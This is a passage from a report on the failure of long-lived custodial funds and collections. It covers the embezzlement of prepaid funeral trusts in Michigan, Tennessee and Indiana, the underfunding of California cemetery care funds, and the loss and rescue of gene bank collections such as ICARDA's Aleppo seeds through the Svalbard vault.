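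Forest Hill had about $29 million in trust, including some $22 million in insurance policies meant to pay for customers' funerals. Smart cashed in the policies. Because a policy surrendered early pays much less than its face value, the trusts immediately lost $9 million. The cash went to his other companies, his son, the sons of two former business associates and accounts that Singer controlled, among other places. Tennessee put the total loss at $20 million.

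Customers found out the money was missing as each funeral came due. Geraldine Story and her husband had prepaid for their funerals more than thirty years earlier. Six hours before her husband's wake in January 2006, she learned he would get a painted wooden casket instead of the bronze one in the contract unless she paid at least $3,995. An employee later told her that the money for her contract had been "skimmed off the top several times".

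On July 6, 2006, Smart announced that Forest Hill could not honor its 13,465 prepaid contracts unless customers paid about $4,000 more for each funeral. He blamed inflation since the 1960s, but he had cashed in the insurance policies meant to cover the rising cost of funerals. If every customer had paid, the surcharge would have raised about $54 million, nearly twice what the trusts had held when he bought the business.

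### Memory Gardens

Robert Nelms and his wife bought Memory Gardens, an Indianapolis cemetery and funeral company, for $27 million in the same month that Smart bought Forest Hill. According to prosecutors, they took all $24 million from its trust fund within days. The lender that financed the down payment had to trust Nelms only until he controlled the fund. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Former cemetery owner avoids prison time* reports that he borrowed $13.5 million for the down payment and that about $13.7 million of the trust money went to repay the loan.

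Singer brokered this deal too, and Katz-Crank worked on it as a lawyer. The three thefts are therefore weaker evidence about cemetery owners in general than three unrelated cases would be. They show that one method worked under the laws of three states, but not how often buyers try it.

### Convictions and recoveries

Smart pleaded guilty to all 39 Michigan charges in September 2011. News On 6 (2011), an Oklahoma broadcaster, reported that he was sentenced to four to twenty years in prison, to be served at the same time as five years for federal tax evasion. The judge ordered him to pay the trusts $48.67 million. The authorities and the cemeteries' new owner had already recovered about $20 million. The two sums come to nearly $70 million, so the order probably covered what was still missing. Smart was 71 and had claimed years earlier to have no cash.

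Green was the first person convicted, in December 2007. In 2008, Bush agreed to return most of the $22 million in a civil settlement; Michigan had not yet charged him with a crime. The end of the Tennessee prosecution is less well documented. A blog post, Fraud Talk's *Clayton Smart's $70 Million Cemetery Embezzlement Case Wraps Up* (2011), reports four years in a Memphis jail for Smart and an order to repay $10 million to Tennessee customers. Its figure for Michigan differs from the attorney general's, so the Tennessee figure may be wrong too.

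*Watchdog swats Citi in death scam* (Barr, 2010) reports that Singer's Tennessee trial ended in a mistrial in May 2010. An Indiana jury later convicted him of five thefts, and IBJ's *Man gets 3 years in cemetery scheme* reports his prison sentence. Katz-Crank was also charged in Indiana, but a jury acquitted her. She sued the officials who had pursued her and lost on appeal, as Justia's *Katz-Crank v. Haskett* (2016) records.

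Nelms pleaded guilty in Indiana and received eight years of home detention and work release. IBJ's *Ex-owner of cemeteries gets prison time* reports that a Michigan judge gave him a harsher sentence of 32 months to ten years in prison for taking $4.2 million from a Grand Rapids cemetery, although he had repaid the money.

Customers in Indiana did better than these sentences might suggest. IBJ's *Sale of Memory Gardens restores $20M in trust funds* describes a settlement in which StoneMor, a large cemetery company, bought the business and agreed to put $14 million into its depleted trusts. A court-appointed receiver had recovered only $5 million of the missing money, so most of the restored money came from a company that had not taken it. StoneMor was willing to pay because Memory Gardens was still a working business with graves and funerals to sell. A cemetery with no graves left to sell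 would have been worth much less to a buyer.

The Indiana customers had also tried to sue as a group, but the state's Court of Appeals upheld a decision not to let them, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Judges rule on issues stemming from cemetery case*. The court reasoned that the receiver, the state's securities commissioner and the pending sale were already restoring the funds. Beneficiaries fared better than in the Axtell case in Missouri, where the attorney general had asked the court to dismiss the complaint.

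Tennessee took over Forest Hill in January 2007. Yeoman reports that the state agreed to honor customers' contracts and planned to refund the extra fees. That did not help Donna VanDyke Tacker, who had refused to pay Forest Hill another $4,600 for her mother's funeral and had paid a different funeral home $5,440.

### Why the safeguards failed

Nelms emptied the perpetual care fund in Indiana even though it is irrevocable under state law, meaning that an owner cannot cancel it. In Michigan, LaSalle Bank released the trust money when the new owner asked for it, and the money went to a broker who was helping him. The trust still existed legally, but the owner it was supposed to restrain was choosing who held its money.

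In September 2004 a banker tried to stop the transfers by warning a state auditor that Smart was moving the trust funds to a personal brokerage account. The commissioner replied, with a copy to Smart, that the money could not leave the state and had to stay in accounts bearing the cemeteries' names. Within days Singer opened fourteen new accounts, partly to satisfy the commissioner. The money went into them and out again, and the state took no further action. The commissioner's department licensed more than thirty occupations, and she was also responsible for accountants and boxing.

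Regulators otherwise depended on reports from the owner. Jason Strader, an accountant Smart hired in September 2005, found that nobody had updated the cemeteries' financial records since March. Tennessee officials noticed Forest Hill's risky investments in 2005 but took another year to finish an audit. They blamed the delay on a shortage of staff and the company's poor records. Late paperwork helped Smart because it delayed regulators and could look like ordinary disorganization to outsiders.

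Citigroup also had several warnings. In September 2004, Singer's previous employer told it about irregular movements of cemetery money, some from before Smart's purchase. Managers saw unusual transfers that November and signs of misrepresentation the following February. In May 2006, the head of a company that served as a trustee for the cemeteries accused Singer in writing of unauthorized transfers. Citigroup still did not restrict him. It eventually gave up $750,000 in commissions and paid a $750,000 fine, while a spokesman told American Banker that the matter concerned "one former financial adviser". That is hard to accept, because FINRA found that the warnings had reached his managers.

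Strader's laptop finally exposed Smart. Strader says he quit in February 2006, though DBusiness says Smart's company fired him. He took copies of the financial records to the authorities in Tennessee, who alerted Michigan. Michigan seized its cemeteries in December 2006, 28 months after the sale. The conservator who took charge of them saved nearly $5 million that Smart was days away from cashing out.

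The survival formula in the first section assumes a custodian's risk is the same every year, but much of a for-profit cemetery's risk probably comes with a change of owner. Suppose a cemetery is sold every twenty years, and each buyer has a 10% chance of being a thief. Its funds have a 59% chance of surviving five sales, about the same as under a steady 0.5% annual risk for a century. But when the risk comes from sales, one owner's clean record is little evidence about the next owner. The Michigan cemeteries changed hands in 2001, 2004 and 2008.

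### The rules since then

Michigan removed its cemetery commissioner in 2006, and by 2008 its legislature was considering bills to protect the trusts. The state already had a remedy for missing money, but it applies after the money is gone. The Michigan Legislature's *Prepaid Funeral and Cemetery Sales Act* (1986) lets the regulator ask a court to appoint a receiver if an owner has broken the deposit rules and the funds can no longer cover the prepaid contracts.

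Tennessee can act earlier, because its law, in the text published by Counsel Stack, lets the state seek a receivership if a seller of prepaid funerals merely fails to file its annual report. Officials don't have to prove theft first, though someone still has to notice that the report is missing. The state also has an account to protect buyers of prepaid funerals. Under Justia's *2018 Tennessee Code* (2018), once the balance passes a set limit, further receipts go toward burying the poor. That limit is $2.5 million, an eighth of what Forest Hill alone lost, unless the regulator sets a higher one.

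Cemeteries receive little national oversight. *Death Services* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed state regulators. Of those responsible for cemeteries, 88% reported having specific rules for them, up from 77% in 2003. The main federal rule deals with price lists and sales practices, and it mostly covers funeral homes. Regulators disagreed about whether the federal government should do more, and the GAO made no recommendations.

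The rise from 77% to 88% is weak evidence that the money had become safer. The GAO did not check the regulators' answers, and Michigan was one of two states that answered none of its surveys. Michigan also had rules in 2004. The GAO had said in earlier reports that nobody could measure how common problems were, because there were no accurate figures on complaints.

Prepaid money is still being stolen. In May 2026 a Michigan judge sentenced a funeral director, Terry Kaufman, to 85 months to twenty years in prison, a minimum about three years longer than Smart's. The Michigan Attorney General's *Former Huron County Funeral Home Director Sentenced for $1 Million Embezzlement Scheme* (2026) reports that Kaufman's 204 victims lost $1.1 million.

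Nonprofit ownership prevents one kind of theft, since a nonprofit has no shares for a buyer to acquire with the cemetery's own money, but the people who run the organization can still steal from it. MPR News' *Former leader of St. Cloud cemetery accused of embezzling more than $350,000* (2026) reports a civil complaint alleging that the former president of a nonprofit cemetery association in Minnesota took the money between 2020 and 2024 and spent it on himself. He also faces a felony charge, and neither case had produced a verdict by late August. The sum is much smaller than Smart's, but the alleged theft went on for about four years and did not require a sale, a forged certificate or a broker.

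## Cemetery care funds that were too small

A cemetery fund can fail even when nobody steals from it. In a 2017 study, California's Cemetery and Funeral Bureau, which licenses private, nonreligious cemeteries, found that most of the state's endowment care funds earned too little in 2016 to maintain the graves they covered, although every cemetery reported paying in at least what the law required.

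### The California study

As in Michigan, a California cemetery must pay a deposit into its care fund for each space it sells, and it cannot spend the principal. It usually passes this cost on to the buyer. In 2015 the legislature told the bureau to find out whether the funds could cover future upkeep.

In October 2016 the bureau mailed a questionnaire to 191 cemeteries, asking about their age, acreage and how many spaces they had sold and had left. All of them answered. The bureau combined the answers with the accounts the cemeteries had filed for 2012 to 2016. It excluded five small family cemeteries and six that had not filed their required reports, leaving 180. The six were probably not among the best-run, so excluding them may make the results look slightly better than they should.

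The bureau applied one general model to all 180 cemeteries. A full actuarial study would have projected each cemetery's prices, investments and building projects under several economic scenarios. The model's main assumptions were that a sold-out cemetery spends 80% as much per space as it did in 2016, that the funds yield their five-year average of 4.66% a year in spendable income, and that they still grow at least as fast as inflation after paying out that income.

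The cemeteries had sold about 8.3 million spaces that came with a deposit into a care fund. Maintaining these spaces would cost $94.0 million a year in the long run, but the funds earned $41.3 million in 2016. At a 4.66% yield, closing the gap would take another $1.13 billion of principal, nearly as much as the $1.20 billion the funds already held.

Only 21 of the 180 cemeteries had enough income to care for the spaces they had already sold. The bureau estimated how much the other cemeteries' funds would have to grow with each future sale to cover both old and new spaces.

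| Cemeteries | Income for spaces already sold | Average yield | Growth needed per future sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Sufficient | Not given | Minimal |
| 117 | Too low | 5.44% | $431 |
| 42 | Too low, with weaker prospects | 3.23% | $2,876 |

Most of the 42 cemeteries in the last row are small, and 34 of them opened before the state required care funds.

The $1.13 billion shortfall is a rough figure. The funds' income in 2016 was only 3.4% of their market value, but the bureau used the 4.66% average to calculate the principal needed to fill the gap. Using 4.66% throughout reduces the shortfall to about $0.8 billion, and using 3.4% throughout raises it to about $1.5 billion.

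The 80% assumption matters about as much. The bureau reasoned that a cemetery with nothing left to sell would employ fewer people and might reduce maintenance to the minimum required by state law. The estimate therefore allows for worse care than buyers saw when they bought their plots. If costs stayed at their 2016 level, the bureau's method would give a shortfall of about $1.6 billion.

### The sum for one grave

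Upkeep of $94.0 million for 8.3 million spaces comes to $11.34 each. This is an average across graves, crypts (spaces for coffins in a building) and niches for ashes. A grave surrounded by grass probably costs more than a niche in a wall. Taking the average anyway, the principal needed for one grave is:

$11.34 / 0.0466 = $243

The legal minimum deposit was $117, or $4.50 per square foot for a grave of 26 square feet. At 4.66%, that earns $5.45 a year, less than half the cost of upkeep. About 60% of cemeteries deposited more than the minimum for spaces they sold in 2016. The average deposit for a grave that year was $329, though a few very high deposits, including one of $3,446, raised the average.

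The $243 is enough only if the principal keeps up with rising costs after the cemetery has spent the 4.66%. Suppose instead that 4.66% is the fund's whole return and that costs grow by 2.5% a year. The endowment formula from the first section then gives:

$11.34 / (0.0466 − 0.025) = $525

The second figure is this report's calculation, not the bureau's. The better estimate depends on what the fund owns. A conventional bond pays interest and eventually returns the original sum, so a fund that holds bonds and spends all the interest does not grow, and needs roughly $525. A fund that holds shares may pay out 4.66% and still grow, so it may need only $243. The minimum deposit was too small in both cases.

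California law forbids spending a cemetery care fund's principal, so a fund that is too small pays for a shrinking share of the upkeep rather than running out of money. If a $117 deposit earns 4.66% a year and never grows, while costs rise by 2.5% a year, it covers 48% of the upkeep in the first year and 14% after fifty years. The fund never misses a payment or reaches zero, so nothing forces the owner or the regulator to act.

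### Why the funds fell short

California set its minimum deposit as a fixed sum that only the legislature could change. In 1939 it was $6.50 for a grave. The legislature raised it slowly, nine times over the next seventy years. A 1992 law set it at $58.50, and it stayed there until January 2009, when it rose to $117. Consumer prices rose by about half in that time.

Inflation explains only part of the shortfall. From 1939 to 2009, the minimum rose eighteenfold and consumer prices about fifteenfold, so the legislature eventually caught up. But the first minimum was already too low. A $6.50 deposit made in 1939 that kept pace with consumer prices would have been worth about $112 in 2016, less than half of the $243 needed. Later increases added no money for graves that cemeteries had already sold, because each buyer pays only once.

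Most states avoid fixed sums by requiring a percentage of the plot's price, often 10% to 20%, so deposits rise with prices. The actuary Hayden Burrus recommended this approach in a 2001 article in the trade magazine International Cemetery & Funeral Management, though he thought most states had chosen their rates through "political compromise and legislative fiat". Fixed minimums can stay in place for a long time. In 2017 Nebraska still required only 25 cents per square foot at some cemeteries, the same rate California had set in 1939.

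Many early graves came with no deposit. Of the 195 cemeteries the bureau licensed, 142 opened before September 7, 1955, when care funds became compulsory for new cemeteries. All but four of the older ones later set up funds voluntarily, but by then they had sold many graves. The study's shortfall estimate of $94.0 million covers only spaces that came with a deposit. Cemeteries have to mow around the others too, so the full shortfall is larger.

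Cemeteries outside California have this problem too. Marketplace's *Who pays to maintain old graves at a cemetery?* (2024) describes Green-Wood Cemetery in Brooklyn, which opened in 1838 and where more than 570,000 people are buried. Laws requiring care funds are only fifty to a hundred years old, so a cemetery as old as Green-Wood has deposits for only some of its graves. Green-Wood's former president said in 2023 that he had begun worrying about running out of space more than twenty years earlier.

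Most California cemeteries, including those with decades of sales ahead, also spent all their funds' income every year, which state law allowed. Under the study's assumptions, a $117 deposit would grow to the required $243, after inflation, in about sixteen years if the cemetery left the income in the fund. But an owner who saves the income has to pay for today's mowing out of sales, and the benefit may go to whoever owns the cemetery decades later. The bureau also noted that some cemeteries sell too little to cover upkeep while the fund grows.

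Spending rules also affected how trustees invested. Many states let a cemetery spend interest and dividends but not capital gains, the profit from selling an investment for more than it cost. A trustee who needs cash for maintenance therefore has a reason to buy bonds, even if shares would make the fund larger in the long run. California's rule was less strict, requiring cemeteries to add at least half of the gains from investments sold to principal and letting them spend the rest.

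Burrus compared two funds of $100,000, one with 90% in bonds and the other 90% in shares. After twenty years with no withdrawals, the first would have about $336,000 and the second about $757,000. He was right that the distinction between income and gains is arbitrary, because a dollar of either buys the same amount of mowing. But he assumed that shares would keep returning more than 10% a year, and he published his example just after a long boom. Over the next ten years, American shares returned less than bonds.

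The California model also handled the cost of large repairs poorly. Burrus separates routine mowing from jobs that come up every few decades, such as repaving roads and replacing roofs. At 5% inflation, a $50,000 repair in 2000 would cost $133,000 in 2020 and $6.6 million in 2100. The bureau did not project when such work would be needed, so a cemetery that has just repaved its roads will look cheaper to maintain than it is.

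### New buyers paying for old graves

The cemeteries expected to sell about 4.0 million more spaces. The bureau calculated that if the funds grew by an average of $526 per sale, in 2016 dollars, every fund could be sufficient by the time the last space was sold. The similarity to the $525 above is a coincidence. Of the $526, $243 would maintain the new buyer's own space, and the other $283 would make up for what earlier buyers had not paid.

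This plan works only if the sales happen. If the cemeteries sold half as many spaces, the old shortfall would be spread over half as many buyers, and the amount needed per sale would rise to about $809. Higher charges might also drive some buyers away. The amount needed rises quickly when little land is left, and the 42 weakest cemeteries would need $2,876 per sale.

Demand for graves is also falling. Marketplace cites a National Funeral Directors Association forecast that 64% of Americans who die in 2026 will be cremated, rising to more than 82% by 2045. Some families buy a niche for the ashes, for which the minimum deposit was only $70, and others buy no cemetery space. Many California cemeteries need money from new customers to care for the graves of people buried decades ago, whereas Alcor's lump sums are meant to cover each patient's own storage.

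### After the last plot

When a cemetery runs out of plots, it loses the sales income that had been paying for upkeep its care fund couldn't cover. The owner can cut staff and maintenance, but less security means more vandalism, and neglected repairs become more expensive. Eventually the cemetery may cost more to keep than it brings in, and the owner may give up the license.

The bureau then takes control of the care fund, but it has no duty to maintain the grounds. It can pay for some work from the fund's income while it looks for a new operator. Operators are hard to find because there are few or no plots to sell and whoever takes over may be liable for years of neglected maintenance, according to the Assembly Committee on Local Government's *SB 1312 (Richardson)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. Relatives and volunteers often end up doing the work.

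Lincoln Memorial Park in Carson, near Los Angeles, opened in 1934. In August 2023 its owner closed the gates, stopped maintaining the grounds and asked the state's cemetery bureau to cancel the licenses. The state senator for the area attributed this to health problems. Neither the city nor the county could take over the upkeep, and the cemetery suffered theft, vandalism and damage to graves. The care fund remained after the owner left, but using it for upkeep required someone to run the cemetery.

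Even a large care fund does not guarantee that a failed cemetery will find a new operator. In 2025 the bureau revoked the license of Mount Tamalpais Cemetery in San Rafael after finding that millions of dollars had gone into improper investments and personal expenses. The bureau secured more than $50 million for that cemetery and three others under the same owner. A year later Mount Tamalpais was still overgrown and had no licensed operator.

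More cemeteries may follow. In a 2024 review, the bureau found that 43 of its 192 licensed cemeteries had both an underfunded care fund and few spaces left to sell.

### What California has tried

The bureau's main recommendation in 2017 was to raise the minimum deposit for a grave to $250 or 10% of the price, whichever was greater, and to adjust the $250 for inflation each year. It estimated from industry price data that this would make the average deposit $562 per grave. In June 2026 a workgroup the bureau had convened was still asking for a requirement that recommended rates take effect promptly, and for limited power to adjust the minimums without a new law.

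The state will also repeat the study. Under *Business and Professions Code section 7612.11* (Public.Law), cemeteries must supply new data by January 1, 2028, and the bureau must report to the legislature a year later. The bureau had proposed a follow-up by January 2023. It depends on license fees and may be short of money when the new report is due. The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions' *Background Paper for the Cemetery and Funeral Bureau* (2024) records the bureau's projection that its operating fund would become insolvent in the 2028–29 fiscal year.

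A separate reform addresses the bias toward bonds. Since January 2021, California law has let cemeteries apply to spend a fixed percentage of their fund's total value each year, up to 5%, whether the money comes from interest, dividends or gains. The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *Initial Statement of Reasons* lists the conditions, including an estimate of how much the fund will need once the cemetery stops selling.

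Basing payouts on a fund's total value instead of its income lets trustees invest for growth, but it also removes a safeguard. A cemetery that can spend only income cannot spend much in a bad year, whereas one that takes 5% of the total may have to sell investments after their price has fallen. The 5% cap is also generous, because if costs grow by 2.5% a year, a fund paying out that much must earn about 7.5%, plus fees, to keep up. The reform can help a fund grow faster, but it cannot replace deposits that buyers never made.

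The legislature has had more trouble deciding who should look after abandoned cemeteries. Laws passed in 2015 and 2021 let courts appoint temporary managers and let counties step in, with reimbursement from the fund's income. SB 777, a 2025 bill, would have moved abandoned cemeteries into public cemetery districts, raised the bureau's fees by 150%, and used half the money from the higher fees for grants.

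Local agencies objected that they would inherit the work without a lasting way to pay for it. The Orange County LAFCO's *Legislative Report (July 2025)* (2025), from a commission that oversees local government boundaries, called the plan a "non-starter" for that reason. The version that became law, reproduced in the Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *Senate Bill No. 777* (2025), required only a workgroup and a report. The bureau delivered the report on June 1, 2026.

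A stronger law followed on September 27, 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 1312* (2026), a county that finds a cemetery abandoned must give the owner 90 days to fix the dangers the county has identified. If the owner doesn't, the county must declare the cemetery abandoned and can take ownership. Within three years of taking ownership, it must take over the care fund, which it can spend only on that cemetery. The county can hand the work to a nonprofit, which doesn't need a cemetery license as long as it sells no new plots.

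The law gives an abandoned cemetery a possible new operator, which Lincoln Memorial Park lacked in 2023, but it adds no money to the care fund. The legislative committee had warned in July that local governments would probably face the same costs that had deterred private operators. Maryland created a fund for abandoned and neglected cemeteries in 2025, but the Maryland General Assembly's *Abandoned and Neglected Cemeteries Fund* (2025) authorizes the governor to budget only $250,000 for it. In California, a county that takes over an underfunded cemetery will have to cover the shortfall with taxes or donations, or let maintenance lapse.

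## Gene bank losses and the rescue of the Aleppo collection

Neglect is harder to notice in a gene bank than in an underfunded cemetery, where visitors can see the long grass. Seeds die in storage, and a dead seed looks much like a living one, so a gene bank can lose its collection while the building looks well kept and the freezers run normally.

Gene banks store samples of plants, mostly crops and their wild relatives, for breeders, researchers and farmers to use later. Each sample is called an accession and is usually a packet of seeds from one variety or one wild population. A breeder looking for resistance to a new wheat disease may need to test thousands of old varieties that no one has grown commercially for decades. Some of those varieties have vanished from the fields where collectors found them, so a bank that loses its sample may have nowhere to get another. A gene bank's duty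 to preserve its samples has no end date, and the people it serves include farmers not yet born.

### Keeping seeds alive

Most crop seeds tolerate drying and freezing. A gene bank dries them to about 2–6% moisture, seals them in airtight packets and, for long-term storage, keeps them at about −20°C. According to *New technologies to improve the ex situ conservation of plant genetic resources* (2021), seeds treated this way may last "perhaps many decades". Staff also have to produce the seed, clean it, check it for disease, test whether it still germinates and send it to people who request it.

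Regular testing matters because germination rates fall slowly at first and then quickly, which gives little early warning. In the standard model of seed ageing, the lifespans of the seeds in one packet follow a bell curve. Suppose the average lifespan is 60 years and the standard deviation is 15. Then 98% of the seeds are still alive after 30 years, 84% after 45, 50% after 60 and 16% after 75. A curator who tests the packet at year 30 sees almost no change, but if the next test is at year 60, half the seeds are dead by then. Like the underfunded endowment in the first section, the packet looks healthy for most of its life.

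Before too many seeds die, staff must regrow the sample by sowing some of the seeds and harvesting a fresh supply. Regrowing can also damage the collection. A traditional variety is usually a mixture of slightly different plants, and a valuable gene may be rare among them. If 5% of the plants carry it, a curator who regrows the sample from 100 plants has a 0.6% chance of losing it. With only 20 plants, the chance is 36%. Even if the gene is lost, the packet will still be full of healthy seed. Pollen from a neighboring plot can also change a variety, and a mistake in drying or labeling may go unnoticed until someone opens the packet years later.

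Some crops cannot be stored as dry seed, and others do not grow true to type from seed. Gene banks therefore keep most of their apples, grapes, coffee and cocoa as living plants, which need weeding and watering every season and are exposed to pests, storms and fire. About 7% of the world's accessions grow in such field collections, and only 13% of those have a safety duplicate, a second copy at another site.

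### FAO's count

The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) assesses the world's gene banks about once a decade. Its *Third Report on the State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources* (2025) puts their holdings at over 5.9 million accessions. National gene banks hold 84% of these, and 13 international ones hold most of the rest. The total overstates the stock of crops because about one accession in nine belongs to a British research collection of thale cress, a small weed that geneticists study.

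Countries reported regrowing about a third of their accessions between 2012 and 2019, but another 24% still needed it. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about six years, even if no other samples deteriorated. The real backlog may be larger, since a bank that does not test its seeds cannot know which ones are dying. Twenty-five countries described problems with their storage, including power cuts, worn-out equipment and a lack of facilities for germination tests.

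The figures for second copies are more encouraging. At the end of 2022, 41% of all accessions had a safety duplicate, up from 15% in 2014. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store in the Norwegian Arctic, held more than a million of the duplicates, or 43%. The Norwegian government and the Crop Trust, a nonprofit that raises money for gene banks, had helped depositors pay for packing and shipping.

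Some species' collections are much less well duplicated than the average. FAO lists 299 species for which a single gene bank holds at least 95% of the world's accessions and has duplicated fewer than half of those it holds. For 80% of these species, the main collection has no safety duplicates.

Gene bank collections in Latin America and the Caribbean appear to be shrinking. According to FAO's *The Regional Launch for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), the region's holdings fell by 15%, to about 500,000 accessions, and some countries lost more than 70% of their collections. The summary gives no starting year, and part of the fall may come from changes in reporting. FAO's previous assessment combined figures from more than 400 sources, mixing long-term collections with breeders' working stocks and counting some collections more than once. The new assessment counts only long-term collections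 and samples due to join them. The number of reporting countries in the region also fell, from 33 to 19.

Other evidence is mixed. Between 2010 and 2019, gene bank staffing declined in 8 of the 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries that reported on it, and funding declined in 7 of 12. Yet the countries whose buildings and equipment had deteriorated reported 28% more accessions than before. These figures cannot distinguish dead seeds from changes in bookkeeping. The region's low 14% rate of safety duplication is a firmer reason for concern, because most of what a bank there loses has no designated replacement.

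### Floods, fires and war

The Philippines lost accessions from its national gene bank to a flood in 2006 and a fire in 2012, and had to send collectors out again to replace them. Recollecting works only if farmers still grow the variety, or the wild plant still grows where collectors first found it. Even then, the new sample may differ genetically from the old one.

Looters struck Sudan's national gene bank during the civil war that began in 2023. Environmental Health News' *Conflicts threaten global crop diversity as seed banks are looted or destroyed*, a short summary of an article by the journalist Fred Pearce, lists Sudan among war zones where people have looted, bombed or abandoned seed banks. The summary does not report how much Sudan lost. At the end of 2022, the country's agricultural research agency had the world's fourth-largest pearl millet collection.

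Reports that Ukraine's national seed bank burned in 2022 were wrong. The bank is in Kharkiv, which was under heavy Russian bombardment, but the damaged building was a nearby research facility. Campbell, in *Ukraine's giant seed bank*, attributes this account to the Crop Trust, which gave no further details for security reasons. Reuters could not establish the cause of the damage.

It was still a narrow escape. Only 4% of the roughly 150,000 samples in Ukraine's bank had a backup in Svalbard. The Crop Trust offered money for copying the rest, but its director, Stefan Schmitz, estimated that Ukraine could back up 10% of the collection within a year at best, because staff first had to sow the seeds and wait for a harvest. Shipping the original seeds would have been quicker, but Schmitz doubted it was feasible during a war. A custodian that starts making copies when the danger arrives may therefore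 have time to save only a small part of its collection.

### The Aleppo collection

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) ran its gene bank at Tel Hadia, 33 kilometers south of Aleppo, Syria. In 2012 the bank held 141,052 accessions, mainly of wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas, faba beans and plants for grazing. Many came from the Fertile Crescent, the part of the Middle East where farming began, and some of the varieties had probably disappeared from farmers' fields.

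ICARDA was among the first depositors when the Svalbard vault opened in 2008. The vault is inside a mountain, 130 meters above sea level and at the end of a 120-meter tunnel, and keeps seeds at −18°C. A 1920 treaty keeps Svalbard demilitarized. Depositors still own their seeds, and only they can withdraw them. They must also test their original samples and send fresh duplicates when the old ones age, because the vault only stores the boxes.

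When war broke out in Syria in March 2011, ICARDA already had more than 100,000 samples in Svalbard. Its staff kept working and sent another 14,363 in three shipments (2012, 2013 and 2014). They scheduled the shipments according to the fighting around Aleppo, and the vault opened specially to receive the boxes. ICARDA kept the operation out of the press until April 2014, three months after the last shipment.

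The last staff had to leave Tel Hadia later that year. By then Svalbard held 116,476 of ICARDA's samples, or 83% of the collection. Staff had also sent 13,939 accessions to Turkey because no other gene bank had duplicates of them. About a fifth of the collection reached Svalbard or Turkey only after the war had started. Various other institutes held older duplicates of some accessions, under different legal agreements.

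In September 2015 ICARDA began taking its seeds out of Svalbard, the first withdrawal in the vault's history. Each packet held enough seed to preserve an accession but too little to share with breeders, so ICARDA had to grow more seed before it could reopen as a working gene bank. It grew the cultivated wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas in Morocco. In Lebanon it grew faba beans, grazing plants and wild relatives of crops, many of which need more careful handling. The Lebanese site has 240 cages that keep out stray pollen, and bumblebees pollinate the plants inside most of them.

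ICARDA withdrew the boxes in batches over several years, so many of the duplicates stayed safe in the vault while the first crops grew. From 2016 it regrew more than 30,000 samples a year. By September 2020 it had regrown the samples it had stored in Svalbard and deposited 81,007 new duplicates in the vault. Building up enough seed of every accession would take several more harvests, until 2030 or later.

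The rebuilt collection had 144,907 accessions in April 2020, slightly more than the old one, but some crops had shrunk. ICARDA had almost 3,000 more lentil accessions than in 2012, but about 1,900 fewer pea, 1,000 fewer chickpea and 800 fewer faba bean accessions. Six groups of crops together had about 5,000 fewer accessions. Some of the missing accessions may have been duplicates that ICARDA chose not to keep, or plants it had reclassified, so the difference doesn't measure how many were lost. But new lentils cannot replace missing peas, so a custodian that reports only its total could hide such a loss.

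The buildings and equipment of the gene bank near Aleppo were still intact when ICARDA's local staff lost access in September 2015, contrary to Campbell's statement that the gene bank was destroyed. At least two armed groups occupied the site, and ICARDA could monitor it only from a distance until April 2017. By late 2020, ICARDA did not know what had happened to the seeds. Long power cuts had probably harmed them, even if nobody had touched the packets.

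The rescue also required land, skilled staff, money and legal standing, which the vault could not supply. Morocco's agricultural research institute offered a site, and ICARDA already had a station in Lebanon and staff who could grow hundreds of different species. National institutes and international donors paid for the new buildings and the regrowing, but the work needs extra money for more than ten years, and ICARDA has to plan for years when funding falls short. ICARDA holds its collection in trust for the world under a treaty on crop diversity, and this status let it continue as an international gene bank after leaving Syria. If ICARDA had dissolved in 2014, the seeds in Svalbard would have stayed frozen, but someone would have had to settle who could withdraw them and who would pay to grow them.

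### The siege of Leningrad

The best-known earlier rescue took place without a distant vault. In the 1920s and 1930s, the botanist Nikolai Vavilov built what was then the world's largest seed collection at an institute in Leningrad, now St. Petersburg. German forces cut off the city in September 1941, and hundreds of thousands of people starved. The institute's staff guarded the collection from looters, rats and the cold through the first winter. Several starved to death rather than eat the rice, peanuts and other food in the collection.

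Vavilov was absent during the siege because Soviet police had arrested him in 1940. He died in prison in 1943. The collection was therefore in danger from both the besieging army and the government that owned it. It survived, and the institute, which now bears Vavilov's name, still holds about 200,000 accessions.

The Leningrad staff had to protect the original seeds because they had no complete second copy somewhere safe. ICARDA's staff were brave too, but they used the time they had to send copies abroad, after which they could leave. No custodian can count on its employees being willing to starve to protect a collection. Leningrad is also famous partly because its collection survived, and other collections may have been lost despite equally devoted staff.

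### When a second copy helps

Suppose a collection is kept at two sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any given year, and the custodian always replaces a lost copy before the next year begins. The collection disappears only if both sites fail in the same year. If their risks are unrelated, the chance of this each year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The collection then has a 99% chance of lasting a century, compared with 37% for a single copy.

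But some events can destroy both copies at once. Let h be the total annual risk at each site and s the part of it that comes from such shared events. Then:

annual chance of losing both copies ≈ s + (h − s)²

With h at 1%, the results are:

| Annual risk that both sites share | Chance that at least one copy lasts 100 years |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 60% |
| 1% (the whole risk) | 37% |

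A second copy raises the chance of survival from 37% to 60% if half the risk is shared, but adds nothing if all of it is shared. Further copies do not solve the problem, because they reduce only the risk that is not shared. Ten copies in the same city are no safer than two in a war that destroys the city. The same arithmetic applies to any stored copy, including AI model weights.

The 99% figure also depends on fast replacement. Two sites with unrelated risks have about a 91% chance of preserving the collection for a century if the custodian takes five years to replace a lost copy, and a 60% chance if it never replaces it. ICARDA is closer to the five-year case. Five years after its first withdrawal from Svalbard, it had returned new duplicates equal to about 70% of the number it had stored there in 2014.

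Aleppo and Svalbard had different weather, power supplies and governments, and only Aleppo was in a war zone, but the two collections shared some risks. The duplicates came from ICARDA's own seed stocks, so a fault in drying or labeling before shipment could have affected both copies. Seeds also age in both places, and a depositor that stops regrowing its originals will probably stop replacing its duplicates too. Both copies depended on ICARDA, since nobody else could withdraw the boxes from Svalbard.

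The vault needs maintenance as well. In 2019, eleven years after it opened, Norway had to waterproof the entrance because the frozen ground near the surface was melting. Svalbard's success has also concentrated the world's backups in one place. If the vault failed, the originals would survive, but more than a million accessions would lose a safety duplicate at once, and gene banks would need years to grow replacements.

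### Who pays for gene banks

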